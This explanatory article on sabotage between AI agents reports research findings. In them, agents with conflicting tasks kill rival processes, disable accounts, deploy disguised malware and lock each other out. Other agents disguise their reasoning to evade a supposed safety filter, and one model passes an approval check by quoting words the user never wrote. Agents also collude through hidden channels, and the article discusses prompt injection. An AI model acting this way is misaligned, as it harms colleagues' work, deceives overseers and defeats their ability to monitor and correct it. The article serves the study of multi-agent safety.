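# Sabotage between AI agents: system reliability, human oversight and safeguards

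## AI agents that work together, and what counts as sabotage between them

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line, a browser or messages. Companies now run several agents at once on the same code, servers or stream of work. In these multi-agent deployments, agents depend on each other's output or share an environment, so one agent can harm another's task. An agent commits sabotage when it does this knowingly. Sabotage can affect whether the whole system does its job and whether the people in charge find out when it doesn't.

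### How an agent acts

The model inside an agent only produces text. A surrounding program gives it a task and a list of tools, and the model replies with either a message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished, the model gets stuck, or a person stops it. The growing text is called the agent's context, and it has a maximum length. Apart from what the model learned in training, the context is the only information the agent has. The transcript is the stored record of the messages, the tool calls and, if the operator keeps it, the model's written reasoning.

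How much independence a program needs to count as an agent is partly a matter of taste. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the Cooperative AI Foundation, reserves the word "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems and notes that the boundary is not always clear. It uses "principal" for the person or organisation an agent acts for.

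### Orchestrators, subagents and peers

Developers combine agents in two main ways. In one, an orchestrator assigns tasks to subagents, which carry them out and report back. In an example from Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, a customer-support agent has to diagnose a technical fault and know what the customer ordered. Looking up the order would add more than 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of purchase history to its context. A subagent instead reads the history and returns the relevant details in 50 to 100 tokens. The two agents exchange only a request and a summary. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.8, prepares Mythos-class models for all customers*, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code can run hundreds of subagents in parallel within one session.

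Peer agents have no fixed rank. They share an environment, meaning files, servers, accounts, queues or message boards that more than one agent can change, so what one agent does there affects the others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with a defined input and output, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals.

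Real products mix the two. Claude Code has an experimental "agent teams" feature, off by default, in which a lead agent creates tasks and its teammates claim them from a shared list and send each other messages. The lead ranks above the teammates, who are peers. A file lock keeps two teammates from claiming the same task. For the project files, Anthropic's manual, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, only advises dividing the work so that each teammate owns different files.

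### Why companies run several agents

Anthropic describes three situations in which several agents do better than one: when irrelevant material would fill up a single agent's context, when the work splits into parts that can run in parallel, and when the job needs so many tools (often 20 or more) that one agent starts to pick the wrong ones. Hammond and colleagues add that using several agents can make a system more robust, since other agents may succeed where one fails. Multi-agent systems typically use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for an equivalent task. Anthropic also reports seeing teams spend months on elaborate multi-agent designs, then find that better instructions to a single agent worked equally well.

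In one of its own tests, Anthropic had its model Claude Mythos Preview search 15 open-source projects for security flaws. Independent agents, each assigned a limited area of code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens. A group of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 using 27 million, about three times as many per token. But roughly half of the group's finds lay outside the areas assigned to the independent agents. When Anthropic excluded those, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. Only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. The group's advantage therefore came mostly from searching code that the fixed assignments left out.

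Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes Claude agents that share the daily upkeep of a codebase. They sort feedback, plan, write code, review changes and report on progress. Each agent has its own task and schedule, while people set the goals and review the output.

Many of the experiments in later sections use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Three of its lines recur:

- Sonnet is the cheaper line for everyday work, here in versions 4.6 and 5.
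- Opus is the stronger and more expensive line, here in versions 4.6 and 4.8.
- Mythos stands above Opus, with restricted access, here as Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.

All six models date from 2026. Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February, Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February and Mythos Preview on 7 April, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Anthropic's large language models*. Opus 4.8 followed on 28 May and Mythos 5 in June. According to Axios' *Anthropic debuts Sonnet 5 for everyday work* (2026), Sonnet 5 came out on 30 June, and Anthropic says it performs close to Opus 4.8. Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5, which is for general use, as another configuration of the same model as Mythos 5. Newer versions have since replaced several of these models, and Anthropic's *Models overview* now lists Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 at the top.

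### Two conditions for sabotage

One agent sabotages another when it damages the other's work, inputs, access or ability to run, and foresees the damage. Interference is a broader term for any harm one agent does to another's task, intended or not.

An agent foresees what deleting a file will do if its context shows that another agent depends on the file and its reasoning or actions take account of this. "Foresees" in this sense need not be a strong claim about the machine's inner life. If the transcript contains no reasoning, an investigator has to infer foresight from what the agent did. An agent that repeats an act after the harm has appeared in its context is hard to excuse.

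A definition that requires an agent to foresee harm also covers more cases than one that requires it to intend harm. In *Fig*, a system that builds games to draw out particular behaviours from AI models, Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026) define sabotage as "deliberately reducing another agent's ability to achieve its objective". That wording fits an agent that sets out to harm a rival. It fits less well when an agent aims only to finish its own task and accepts the harm as a side effect, and in a shared codebase this second kind of agent is more likely to cause the harm.

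Gu and colleagues' definition is also wider because it includes withholding opportunities. Blocking an opponent is ordinary play in many games, so they require each scenario to state explicitly the norm that the behaviour would break. A definition for workplaces needs a similar condition. An orchestrator that stops a subagent it started foresees that the subagent will no longer be able to run, but stopping it is part of the orchestrator's role and does not count as damage.

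The same work also distinguishes between attempting sabotage, carrying out the act in full, and causing the intended effect. Here, only the last counts as sabotage, and the first two are attempted sabotage. Gu and colleagues found attempts in 43.1% of episodes across 33 sabotage scenarios and five models. They had designed the scenarios to elicit sabotage and told the models to play to win, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents attempt it in ordinary work. They left out Claude because it refused to take part so often.

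### Four test cases

When two agents edit separate copies of the same file, the later save wipes out the earlier one, a problem Anthropic warns Claude Code users about. If neither agent had any sign that the other was at work, this is only interference. It becomes sabotage if the second agent reads a message from the first, such as "I am editing this file", and saves anyway.

An agent may also kill a rival's process. When Anthropic gave three agents incompatible instructions for the same piece of software, some wrote scripts that repeatedly found and killed competing processes. This meets both conditions for sabotage. That each agent was trying to follow its instructions affects only the remedy. An agent that kills a process because it believes the process is left over from its own earlier work has made a mistake. A single kill with no recorded reasoning may not be enough to tell a mistake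 from sabotage, but a loop that keeps killing whatever the rival restarts is clearly sabotage.

The third case is harder to classify. An outsider plants text in a web page, and an agent that reads it starts to pass false sales figures to a colleague. If the text has merely deceived the agent, so that nothing in its context marks the figures as false, the agent interferes and the outsider is the saboteur. If the text contains an instruction to falsify the figures and the agent complies, the agent foresees the damage and commits sabotage on someone else's orders. The colleague receives the same wrong numbers either way, so only the hijacked agent's transcript can show which happened.

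Finally, two agents may secretly collude, that is, cooperate against the wishes or interests of the people they serve. Collusion need not harm any agent. During a 2026 evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Will Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that one of them used filenames inside a compromised software repository to set up a hidden message board for the others. The agents helped each other, so this was not sabotage between them, though it may have been sabotage of Hugging Face. Collusion and sabotage between agents can still occur together, for instance if colluding agents disable another agent whose job is to check their work.

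### Sabotage of the user's own task

AI safety researchers also use "sabotage" for cases where the victim is not another agent. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of leading models that sabotage code while acting as autonomous agents. This sabotage is directed at the people who gave the agent its job and doesn't require a second agent. Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 uses "sabotage risk" even more broadly, to mean the danger that a model's autonomous actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

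Agents can sabotage each other even when each is loyal to its own user. A safety test that examines one agent at a time and checks whether it follows instructions may therefore pass an agent that kills a rival's process. Sabotaging another agent can also harm the saboteur's own user, as when two agents serve the same company and one damages the other's work.

### Human oversight

Human oversight is people's ability to see what agents do, judge it, and correct or stop it in time. Each of these three steps can fail separately, and people can easily mistake a failure in one for a failure in another.

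People can't judge or correct AI behavior they haven't seen, and in 2026 Anthropic failed to notice what its own AI was doing. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company ran an evaluation in which its AI had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, including three incidents in which it hacked real websites. Staff noticed only in a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

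An approval step can exist without any actual review. In Claude Code's agent teams, a teammate in planning mode must submit its plan to the lead for approval before it starts to edit. According to Anthropic, the software approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without a review by the lead or a separate prompt to the user. A person who sees "plan approved" on the screen could therefore wrongly conclude that the plan had been reviewed. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the normal permission checks.

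When the lead asks a teammate to shut down, the teammate may refuse and give a reason. If it agrees, it first finishes its current request or tool call. A user can also stop a teammate directly with a key press. A short delay is harmless for most work, but if the tool call in progress is deleting another agent's files, a user who notices the problem and judges it correctly may still be too late.

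### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues classify the failures of multi-agent systems by the agents' objectives and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same objective fail to align their actions. The researchers trained two copies of an older model, GPT-3.5, on different driving rules. One learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Although both had the goal of letting the vehicle through, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. The accidental overwriting of a file is also miscoordination.

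Conflict is a failure to cooperate between agents whose objectives differ but partly overlap. Precisely, it is any outcome between such agents that falls short of the Pareto frontier, meaning that at least one agent could have done better without any other doing worse. Collusion is cooperation that people do not want. The survey predicts that miscoordination will fade as models get better at communicating, but that conflict and collusion may get worse as models become more capable, because these problems come from the agents' goals.

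Most sabotage between agents falls under conflict, where Hammond and colleagues mention "hacking a system to limit its resources or operational capacity". But they define conflict by its outcome, while sabotage is a kind of act, so some sabotage may not meet their definition. An agent might immediately lock out a rival and complete its own task. If the rival could have gained only at that agent's expense, the result may be on the Pareto frontier, even though the agent committed sabotage. The hijacked agent fits none of the three failures well. It is closer to multi-agent security, which the survey lists as one of seven risk factors that can lead to any of them.

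Anderson applies the scheme to the events of 2026, treating the OpenAI agents as a case of collusion and Anthropic's rival agents as a case of conflict, and warns that a remedy for one may worsen the other. Agents are easier to draw into a secret plan if they readily defer to their peers, but more likely to fight over their task if they hold firmly to it. Hammond and colleagues think that shared objectives are most likely where a single principal deploys all the agents, but this holds only if the principal's instructions are consistent. In Anthropic's experiment they conflicted, because each agent was told to convert the same program into a different language.

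## How agents with conflicting tasks or shared resources come to sabotage each other

The agents that fought over one program in Anthropic's experiment had ordinary instructions. Nobody told them to compete or that they had rivals. They went from a routine software job to attacking each other, and the same steps could occur wherever two agents unknowingly work on the same thing.

### The migration experiment

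In each episode, Anthropic started three copies of one Claude model in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine (a simulated computer). A fourth virtual machine held the backend of a web service, the part users don't see, written in Python. Anthropic told each agent to migrate the backend to another language, which meant rewriting it and replacing the running version with the new one. But each agent got a different target language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and none of them knew about the others at the start. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

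Each job makes sense alone, but they can't all succeed, because once one agent has moved the backend to Rust, the original is no longer there for another to move to Go. Two teams in one company could realistically give such instructions without talking to each other, and Anthropic writes that behaviour it had seen in real deployments inspired the test.

### How the fights escalated

An agent in this position first notices that its work has been undone. It deploys its Rust version, moves on to the next step, and finds a TypeScript version running instead. The cause could be other agents with contradictory instructions, an intruder, or an automatic script left over from the old system.

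According to Anthropic, every model it tested quickly assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose. That assumption gives an agent reason to persist and keep its plans to itself, instead of stopping to ask whether there has been a mix-up.

The agents then protected their own versions and attacked the others', and there is little difference between the two. A common way to protect a program is to run a watchdog, a second program that restarts the first if it stops. If two agents each set up a watchdog for their own version of the same service, the watchdogs can undo each other's work indefinitely, even if neither agent does anything more. Unless it talks to the rival, an agent can then keep its version running only by stopping the rival's watchdog.

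The agents' methods then became more aggressive. Besides killing competing processes in a loop, agents disabled each other's user accounts, and some deployed malicious code disguised as another agent's. Anthropic describes the tools as self-replicating malware that grew more aggressive as the conflict continued.

Some agents used deception for practical reasons. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust version report itself as the TypeScript version so that the rival's watchdog would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent named its kill script to look like a system health monitor because it expected rivals to search for the script by name. When three agents are in conflict, a disguise can also lead the victim to target the wrong one.

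In many episodes, one agent ended the conflict by locking the others out. An agent with root access, meaning unrestricted control of a machine, can remove the others' administrator rights or block them from logging in. In its reasoning about whether to do this, a Mythos Preview agent called the step very aggressive and potentially harmful to real colleagues, but weighed that against the prospect of an endless fight that made the live system unusable. If an agent reasons this way and then locks the others out, the lockout is sabotage.

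The agent's argument has some merit, since a lockout does end the fight, but every agent with root access can make the same argument. Whichever acts first wins, regardless of whether the company would prefer Rust.

### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes:

- Force: one agent locks the others out.
- Passivity: all agents but one refuse to take any further part, which leaves the backend to the one that carries on.
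- Truce: all agents agree to a resolution, by standing down or in some other way.
- Not settled: none of these happens within the four hours.

Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, while dozens with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 never did. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 episodes ended in truce, so its underlying truce rate in this exact set-up is very probably above 90%.

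Agents reached a truce once they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. In many of these episodes they left apologies in text files or in notes on their code changes. They removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a person to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had "behaved badly". In several Mythos 5 episodes the agents held a tournament to decide whose version to keep.

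The four outcomes record only how each fight ended. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. These episodes count as truces, so the 98% doesn't mean that Mythos 5 agents committed sabotage in only 2% of episodes. Anthropic doesn't report what share of episodes included sabotage, but it writes that all the models began to sabotage the others. Sabotage matters to a company even when it ends in a truce, because a locked-out agent does no work until somebody restores its access, and its users may not know why it stopped.

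A company that counted only completed tasks would prefer agents that lock out their rivals, because one of them can then finish its migration, while agents that agree to a truce may finish none and instead ask a person which language to use. But the company's real problem is that its instructions contradict each other, and only the truce brings this to anyone's attention.

### Does a more capable model coordinate better?

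The newer and stronger models had much better outcomes. A post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, summarizes the work as showing that Mythos 5 coordinates far better than earlier models. Anthropic is more cautious, arguing that a model's willingness to cooperate is separate from its other capabilities, and that a model that is better at carrying out plans is not necessarily better at coordinating and may use force sooner.

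Its main evidence is that Mythos-class agents often locked out the others before they settled the conflict productively. A stronger agent can lock out its rivals before anyone notices the misunderstanding, whereas a weaker one with the same aim may fail or need an hour to work out how. The stronger agent's skill also helps it clean up afterwards. Greater capability may thus shorten both the conflict and the time before the first serious damage.

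Another Anthropic test supports the claim better. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. To add work to the shared version, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed set of changes that takes effect once somebody merges it. Anthropic measured how many pull requests were merged and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

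In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but few were merged. The pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of theirs merged, but mainly because they hardly touched each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got their changes merged. Anthropic also tried assigning roles or naming one agent as CEO, but neither made much difference, and the games were bad in every case.

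This ranking follows release date quite closely but doesn't follow capability, since Mythos Preview comes from a more powerful line than Sonnet 5. This suggests that something about how Anthropic trains its newer models matters more than capability. The result also shows a weakness in Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview that isn't apparent from their high merge rates. Agents that avoid conflict by keeping to their own files can't do so when their instructions all concern one backend.

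In another test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates, when each agent held some facts that the others lacked. Groups of Mythos 5 agents picked the better option about 85% of the time, while groups of other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the weaker groups could apparently judge the facts but failed to pool them. This fits Anthropic's view that skill at a task differs from skill at working with others. But Anthropic also reports that groups of more intelligent models performed better, so the two skills aren't independent.

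The LessWrong post asks whether Mythos 5's cooperation is emergent or whether Anthropic deliberately trains for it. If the truces come from training, a more capable model without that training might only lock other agents out faster. Anthropic's results show that capability alone isn't enough for good coordination, but they can't show how much capability contributes.

### An unplanned fight between agents solving maths problems

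Two months before it published the experiment, Anthropic described an unplanned fight between agents in the system card for Mythos 5. A system card is the document on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes at release. Anthropic had used an automated system to review most of its own internal use of the model, including test runs. In one case, the agents had to solve maths problems, and the software that launched them sometimes put several into the same working directory by mistake. Those agents shared files, utilities and a limit on how many requests they could send.

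Many of the agents killed the agents they shared these resources with and tried to avoid being killed themselves. They started processes under disguised names, launched what they called decoys, and wrote background scripts that killed duplicate processes. Some decided to use a "disguised vocabulary" in their reasoning because they had wrongly concluded that a safety filter was scanning it for keywords and killing their processes when it found them.

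These agents conflicted only over shared resources, such as files and a limited number of requests. Their orders were compatible, since one agent solving a maths problem doesn't stop another from solving a different one. But an agent that kills another gains a larger share of the resources and also gets rid of a program that keeps changing its files.

Some of these kills may not have been sabotage, since an agent in a shared directory could easily mistake another agent's process for a leftover of its own. The disguises are also ambiguous, because an agent that hides from a supposed safety filter is trying to evade oversight, which is worrying for a different reason, but isn't necessarily acting against another agent. Anthropic's short account doesn't distinguish the agents that knew they were killing other agents from those that didn't. Where an agent did know, the killing was sabotage, even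 if it began in self-defence.

The same model, Mythos 5, ended 98% of the migration episodes in truce. The most likely reason for the difference is that agents in the migration experiment eventually realised other agents were at work, and left messages for them. An agent that blames a safety filter has nobody to negotiate with. The disguises would have made the confusion worse, because agents that hid their processes were harder for the others to recognise as fellow agents.

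Anthropic calls such fights "very rare" and observed this one instance, but it involved many agents. Anthropic also gives its rates as shares of all the model outputs it monitored, and most agents don't work alongside others. The share of agents that attack others when placed in a shared directory would be more useful to a company that runs several agents on one machine. The card doesn't give that figure, but the word "many" suggests that it was not small.

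The monitors may also have missed some conflicts between agents. Mowshowitz reviews the list of behaviours that Anthropic's monitors looked for in August 2026, which includes serious violations of the user's intent, weakened security, deliberate sabotage of the assigned task and attempts to make agents harder to observe. The list has no separate entry for damage to another agent's work, so an agent that did its own task well but quietly stopped another agent from doing the same might not match any entry.

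### Harm without hostility

Agents can also bring a shared system to a halt without attacking anyone. In another experiment, Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they soon set up background programs that each requested a place 30 times per second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million job requests and accepted 117.

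Each agent had a plausible reason to do this, because when a place becomes free, the agent that asks most often has the best chance of getting it. But asking doesn't create more places. Once every agent asks 30 times per second, none has an advantage, and the system has to process a flood of requests and reject most of them. An agent that then slows down to ease the load just becomes less likely than the others to get a place.

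Anthropic links this failure to how similarly copies of one model behave. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of the 30 agents that came online together gave their separate lines of work exactly the same name. If a group of people faced a congested queue, some would probably wait, some would complain and a few would push in, and the system could cope with those few. Copies of one model are likely to all push in at once.

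The flooding is interference, and it comes close to sabotage only if an agent can see that such requests are overloading the queue and sends them faster anyway. Anthropic mentions no disguises, lockouts or attacks in this experiment. A model trained never to harm its peers might still flood a queue, because no single request looks harmful.

Mowshowitz recounts a case from the August 2026 risk report in which an agent at Anthropic deleted a number of other jobs, apparently by accident. An employee had given the agent an open-ended task that involved starting new agents on a cluster (a group of linked computers) with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't monitoring this employee's AI use. Because of outdated instructions, the new agents skipped the usual permission checks and also ran without monitoring. Staff discovered the agent because of the deletions and shut it down.

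Whoever owned the deleted jobs lost as much as if the agent had intended the harm. The case also shows how much the outcome depends on what an agent is able to do. Skipping permission checks removes the step that would have stopped a mistaken or hostile deletion, even though it doesn't give an agent a motive for sabotage.

### Why the agents escalated

Anthropic offers several explanations that account for different parts of the behaviour. The simplest is that agents follow instructions too literally. A person who asks for new shoes expects the right size and a reasonable price without having to say so. Likewise, an instruction to migrate a backend doesn't include permission to lock out colleagues. Anthropic also observes that capable agents work for longer partly because they get past obstacles without help. An agent with this habit may treat another agent as an obstacle.

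Literal obedience explains why an agent keeps going when it should stop, but not why models with the same instructions behaved so differently, or why some agents gave up or ended the conflict at the expense of their own assignment. At most, the instructions put all the agents under pressure to continue, and some models resisted it better than others.

The fights began because the agents lacked information. Those in the migration experiment didn't know about each other, so they had to guess why their work kept disappearing. In the maths case, the agents wrongly blamed a filter. But lack of information doesn't fully explain the fighting, because some agents continued after learning much about their rivals. The Opus 4.6 agent that planned to pose as the TypeScript version knew that somebody wanted a TypeScript backend, and the Mythos Preview agent that considered a lockout knew that it might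 harm real colleagues.

Researchers could test how much missing information contributes to the fighting by telling the agents about each other at the start and changing nothing else. If most of the fighting stopped, a simple notice would help a lot. Anthropic describes no such comparison.

Anthropic puts most weight on whether a model considers the goals of others, and blames the worst escalation on a recurring inability of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to do so. The truces support this explanation, since they came about when agents recognised that the others were also following instructions. But sabotage also takes insight into others. An agent that disguises its program has to predict what the rival's watchdog will check, and one that renames its script has to predict how the rival will search. These agents predicted their rivals' next moves quite well, but they lacked an accurate idea of why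 the rivals were acting, or enough concern about it to change course.

Better insight into other agents could therefore make sabotage more effective as well as less frequent. The evidence for Anthropic's account also comes from observing which agents reasoned about others and how their episodes ended, so a third factor, such as training that makes a model generally more careful, could explain both. An experiment that prompted half the agents to write down what the others might want before taking any action against them would test the account more directly.

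Agents may also sabotage each other because they are unwilling to stop and ask a person. Companies want agents that make decisions and finish work unsupervised, but that also turn to a person when the situation is ambiguous. Anthropic treats this as an open problem, since training for independence may weaken the habit of deferring. The migration experiment is a hard test because the task did not seem ambiguous to the agent. It had a clear instruction and a clear obstacle, and only someone who could see all three instructions would have known that a person needed to decide.

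Finally, the system allowed the agents to interfere with each other. At least some had root access to the shared machine, and the maths agents could kill each other's processes. The agents' motives would have mattered little if the system had blocked those commands, so separate workspaces and limited permissions are among the obvious remedies.

### Do contradictory orders make the fight inevitable?

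One could object that Anthropic's experiment created the conflict it reported. Three agents can't each move the same backend to a different language, so at least two had to fail. An employee with the same orders and no way to know about the others might also start to suspect deliberate interference.

The objection is right about how often such fights occur. Anthropic chose conditions that lead to conflict, so the outcome shares describe how models behave once in a conflict and provide little evidence of how often agents get into one. The experiment also used three copies of the same model. Copies may escalate together because each responds to an attack as the others would, or they may agree more easily once they start talking. Mythos 5 might reach fewer truces with agents from another company that don't stand down.

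The contradictory orders meant that at least two migrations had to fail, but no agent had to disable accounts or write disguised malware. Every agent could have stopped, reported that another version kept appearing, and asked what to do. The same orders led to a truce in nearly all Mythos 5 episodes and to force or stalemate in most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so the choice of model made a large difference.

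The maths agents are a better counterexample, because their orders were compatible and they still attacked each other after a launch error put them in the same directory. Such errors are easier to make than contradictory assignments, and checking every instruction for conflicts wouldn't catch them. This is a single case, and Anthropic describes it only briefly. But given both this case and the experiment, it is hard to blame the fighting on contradictory orders alone.

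### What Anthropic has tested since

Anthropic's later system cards add little on this question. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, dated 24 July, reports no fight between agents in its findings from internal monitoring. Anthropic had Mythos 5 review a draft of the safety assessment. Mythos 5 noted that the draft didn't discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, and recommended acknowledging that the automated audit had only limited coverage of multi-agent settings. In this audit, one AI model puts another through about 3,200 sessions in simulated scenarios and a third scores the results. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and said it planned to include multi-agent settings in future.

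Less than six weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still described the audit's coverage of multi-agent scenarios as "relatively thin". Both cards include benchmarks of how well several agents work together on a common task, but sabotage is least likely when all the agents want the same result. Neither card lists a repeat of the migration experiment among its evaluations, so the 98% figure applies only to Mythos 5, and its successors could be better or worse.

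Internal monitoring of Fable 5.1 also found no fights between agents. This could mean that the newer models are more peaceful, that Anthropic's launch software no longer puts agents in the same directory, or that the monitors don't check for such fights. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", but according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

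One incident in the Fable 5.1 card involves competition for resources. The model needed more computing power for an experiment and could free some up by deleting another job. A safety check required the user's explicit approval for the deletion. The user did send an approval message, but Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 had passed the check by quoting words the user never wrote. Anthropic doesn't say whose job it was or whether another agent depended on it, so the case may not count as sabotage between agents. Still, Fable 5.1 was under the same pressure as the maths agents, since it was short of a shared resource and could get more by ending another job.

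## How one deceptive or hijacked agent spoils the work of the others

The agents in the migration experiment attacked each other's programs and accounts, which required control of a shared machine. An agent with far less access can also do damage by giving others a false report, a bad plan or a harmful instruction. Agents that trust it then spoil the work themselves, using their own permissions.

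When an orchestrator delegates the reading of a long document, it often sees only the subagent's short summary, so a deceptive or hijacked subagent can easily mislead it. The orchestrator could catch a false summary by reading the document itself, but it delegated the task to avoid doing that.

### Why an agent might deceive others

In most experiments, researchers script an agent's lies or instruct it to deceive, so they know what is false and can measure the damage. These tests show how well the other agents cope with a deceiver, but not how often agents deceive unprompted.

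An outsider can also hijack an agent by planting text disguised as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) explains that a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens, with no fundamental difference between them. It therefore describes prompt injection as a structural feature that developers can't simply fix.

Finally, an agent may deceive others to get its own task done, though there is less evidence of this. The Opus 4.6 agent, for example, planned to pass its Rust program off as the rival's. A milder example comes from the tournaments that some Mythos 5 agents held to settle their conflict. Anthropic describes a Rust agent that looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted defeat and abandoned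 their own users' instructions. The test the Rust agent proposed may have been reasonable, but the agent hid a motive that the others would have wanted to know about.

An agent that receives a false figure usually can't tell which of these origins the figure has, so tests with agents scripted to lie also help predict how agents would respond to a hijacked one. The origin matters more for prevention, since training an agent to be honest with other agents doesn't stop outsiders from planting text.

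### Recognising a liar

Anthropic tested whether an agent can work out that one of its sources is lying. In each episode, a listener agent makes ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't observe. It relies on reports from four scripted scouts, who each cover part of the world, with some overlap. One scout lies at a fixed rate about facts that matter for the decisions. Nobody warns the listener, but a false report will eventually contradict an honest one.

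As the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 0.85, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62. Anthropic compared the models with a policy that trusts every report and one that identifies the liar perfectly. Newer models came closer to the perfect policy, and the models ranked in the same order in four scenarios.

The test is fairly easy for the listener because three of its four sources are honest and the liar is a script that doesn't adapt. A cleverer deceiver might tell the truth until an important decision, or lie only about things nobody else can see.

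### Believing a lone witness

In the hidden-profile test from the previous section, four agents have to pool their private facts. The facts that all four share favour the worse of two options, and only the private facts show that the other is better, so the group has to listen to an agent that disagrees with the rest.

Across 400 episodes per model, only Mythos 5 groups usually chose the better option. Groups of the other models chose it less often than a coin toss would have, because the shared facts favored the worse option and the discussion didn't correct that impression. Anthropic notes that human groups fail similarly when people don't mention what only they know, or mention it and then drop it once the others agree.

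*Consilience* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, HiddenBench, in which 15 models from four families often failed to combine their private facts, and larger or better-reasoning models didn't reliably do better. More intelligent models did do better in Anthropic's test, but the two results may be compatible, because most of that improvement came from Mythos 5, which is newer than HiddenBench.

More suspicion would help in the scout test but hurt in this one. In both, one agent makes a claim that the others don't support. A listener that discounts such claims is safer from the lying scout, but it also dismisses the colleague with the decisive fact. Anthropic concludes that no single level of suspicion can fix both failures, and points out that human institutions make trust conditional. Courts, for example, discount testimony from interested parties but protect a lone witness.

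An agent that keeps observations separate from conclusions could distrust the lying scout, which contradicts what others have observed, and still listen to the lone witness, which contradicts only what the group has concluded. This fails when an agent lies about something only it has seen, because it then looks just like an honest lone witness.

### One liar among five witnesses

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) combined the two problems. The researchers wrote 120 stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Five agents each saw some of the moves and had to work out together where the object ended up. Two of them saw the last move. Each group discussed every story twice, once with all agents honest and once with one of these two witnesses lying. The researchers tested groups of GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Grok-4.5 agents and did not count the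 potential liar's vote.

At least three of four agents settled on the right location in 72.5% of runs when the fifth was also honest, but in only 14.2% when the fifth lied. In roughly half of the failures with a liar, a majority chose the liar's location, and in the rest the agents reached no agreement. Grok-4.5 groups did best when everyone was honest and worst with a liar present, so their skill at pooling information did not protect them.

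The second witness told the truth in every run, and the others discussed its account. But the three remaining agents endorsed the liar's account in 70.7% of their statements and the honest witness's in only 25.4%. In some of the lies, the liar admitted that the last move had happened but claimed to have seen a later one, which made the honest report look outdated. The others may have had no way to disprove this. If so, the best answer was "unknown", which they were free to give, and the runs without agreement are less of a failure than those with a wrong majority. The researchers also ran the models with little or no extended reasoning, so the models might do better with more of it.

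Removing the lying agent didn't solve the problem. In another test with GPT-5.5, the key witness made one statement and left before the discussion. When that statement contained nothing useful, the other agents still found the right place in 93 of 120 runs. When it was a false report, their success rate was 46.7 percentage points lower, close to the result when the liar stayed. A company that shuts down a hijacked agent therefore also has to find and correct what that agent told the others.

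Yan and colleagues also brought three observers into the discussion that had seen none of the moves. Wrong majorities fell by 90%, but correct ones also became less common. The observers seldom endorsed either witness. They made the group more suspicious but no better at finding the truth. Adding them is still worthwhile where a wrong answer does more harm than no answer.

### Saboteurs that seem cooperative

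In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave one agent in a team hidden instructions to appear helpful while steering the group towards failure in one of four ways. They tested three communication structures: peers that discuss and vote, a coordinator that hands out work and collects the results, and a layered team in which a planner, specialists and a final checker work in sequence. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on six sets of tasks that included programming, mathematics and general knowledge.

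Averaging their results over the six sets gives these losses of accuracy, in percentage points:

| What the hidden saboteur does | Peers | Coordinator | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for a plausible but worse answer | 8.7 | 9.0 | 8.7 |
| Shifts the group to a different problem | 11.7 | 7.2 | 11.3 |
| Presents invented facts as common knowledge | 18.8 | 9.3 | 12.2 |
| Drags out the discussion | 1.3 | −0.3 | 1.2 |

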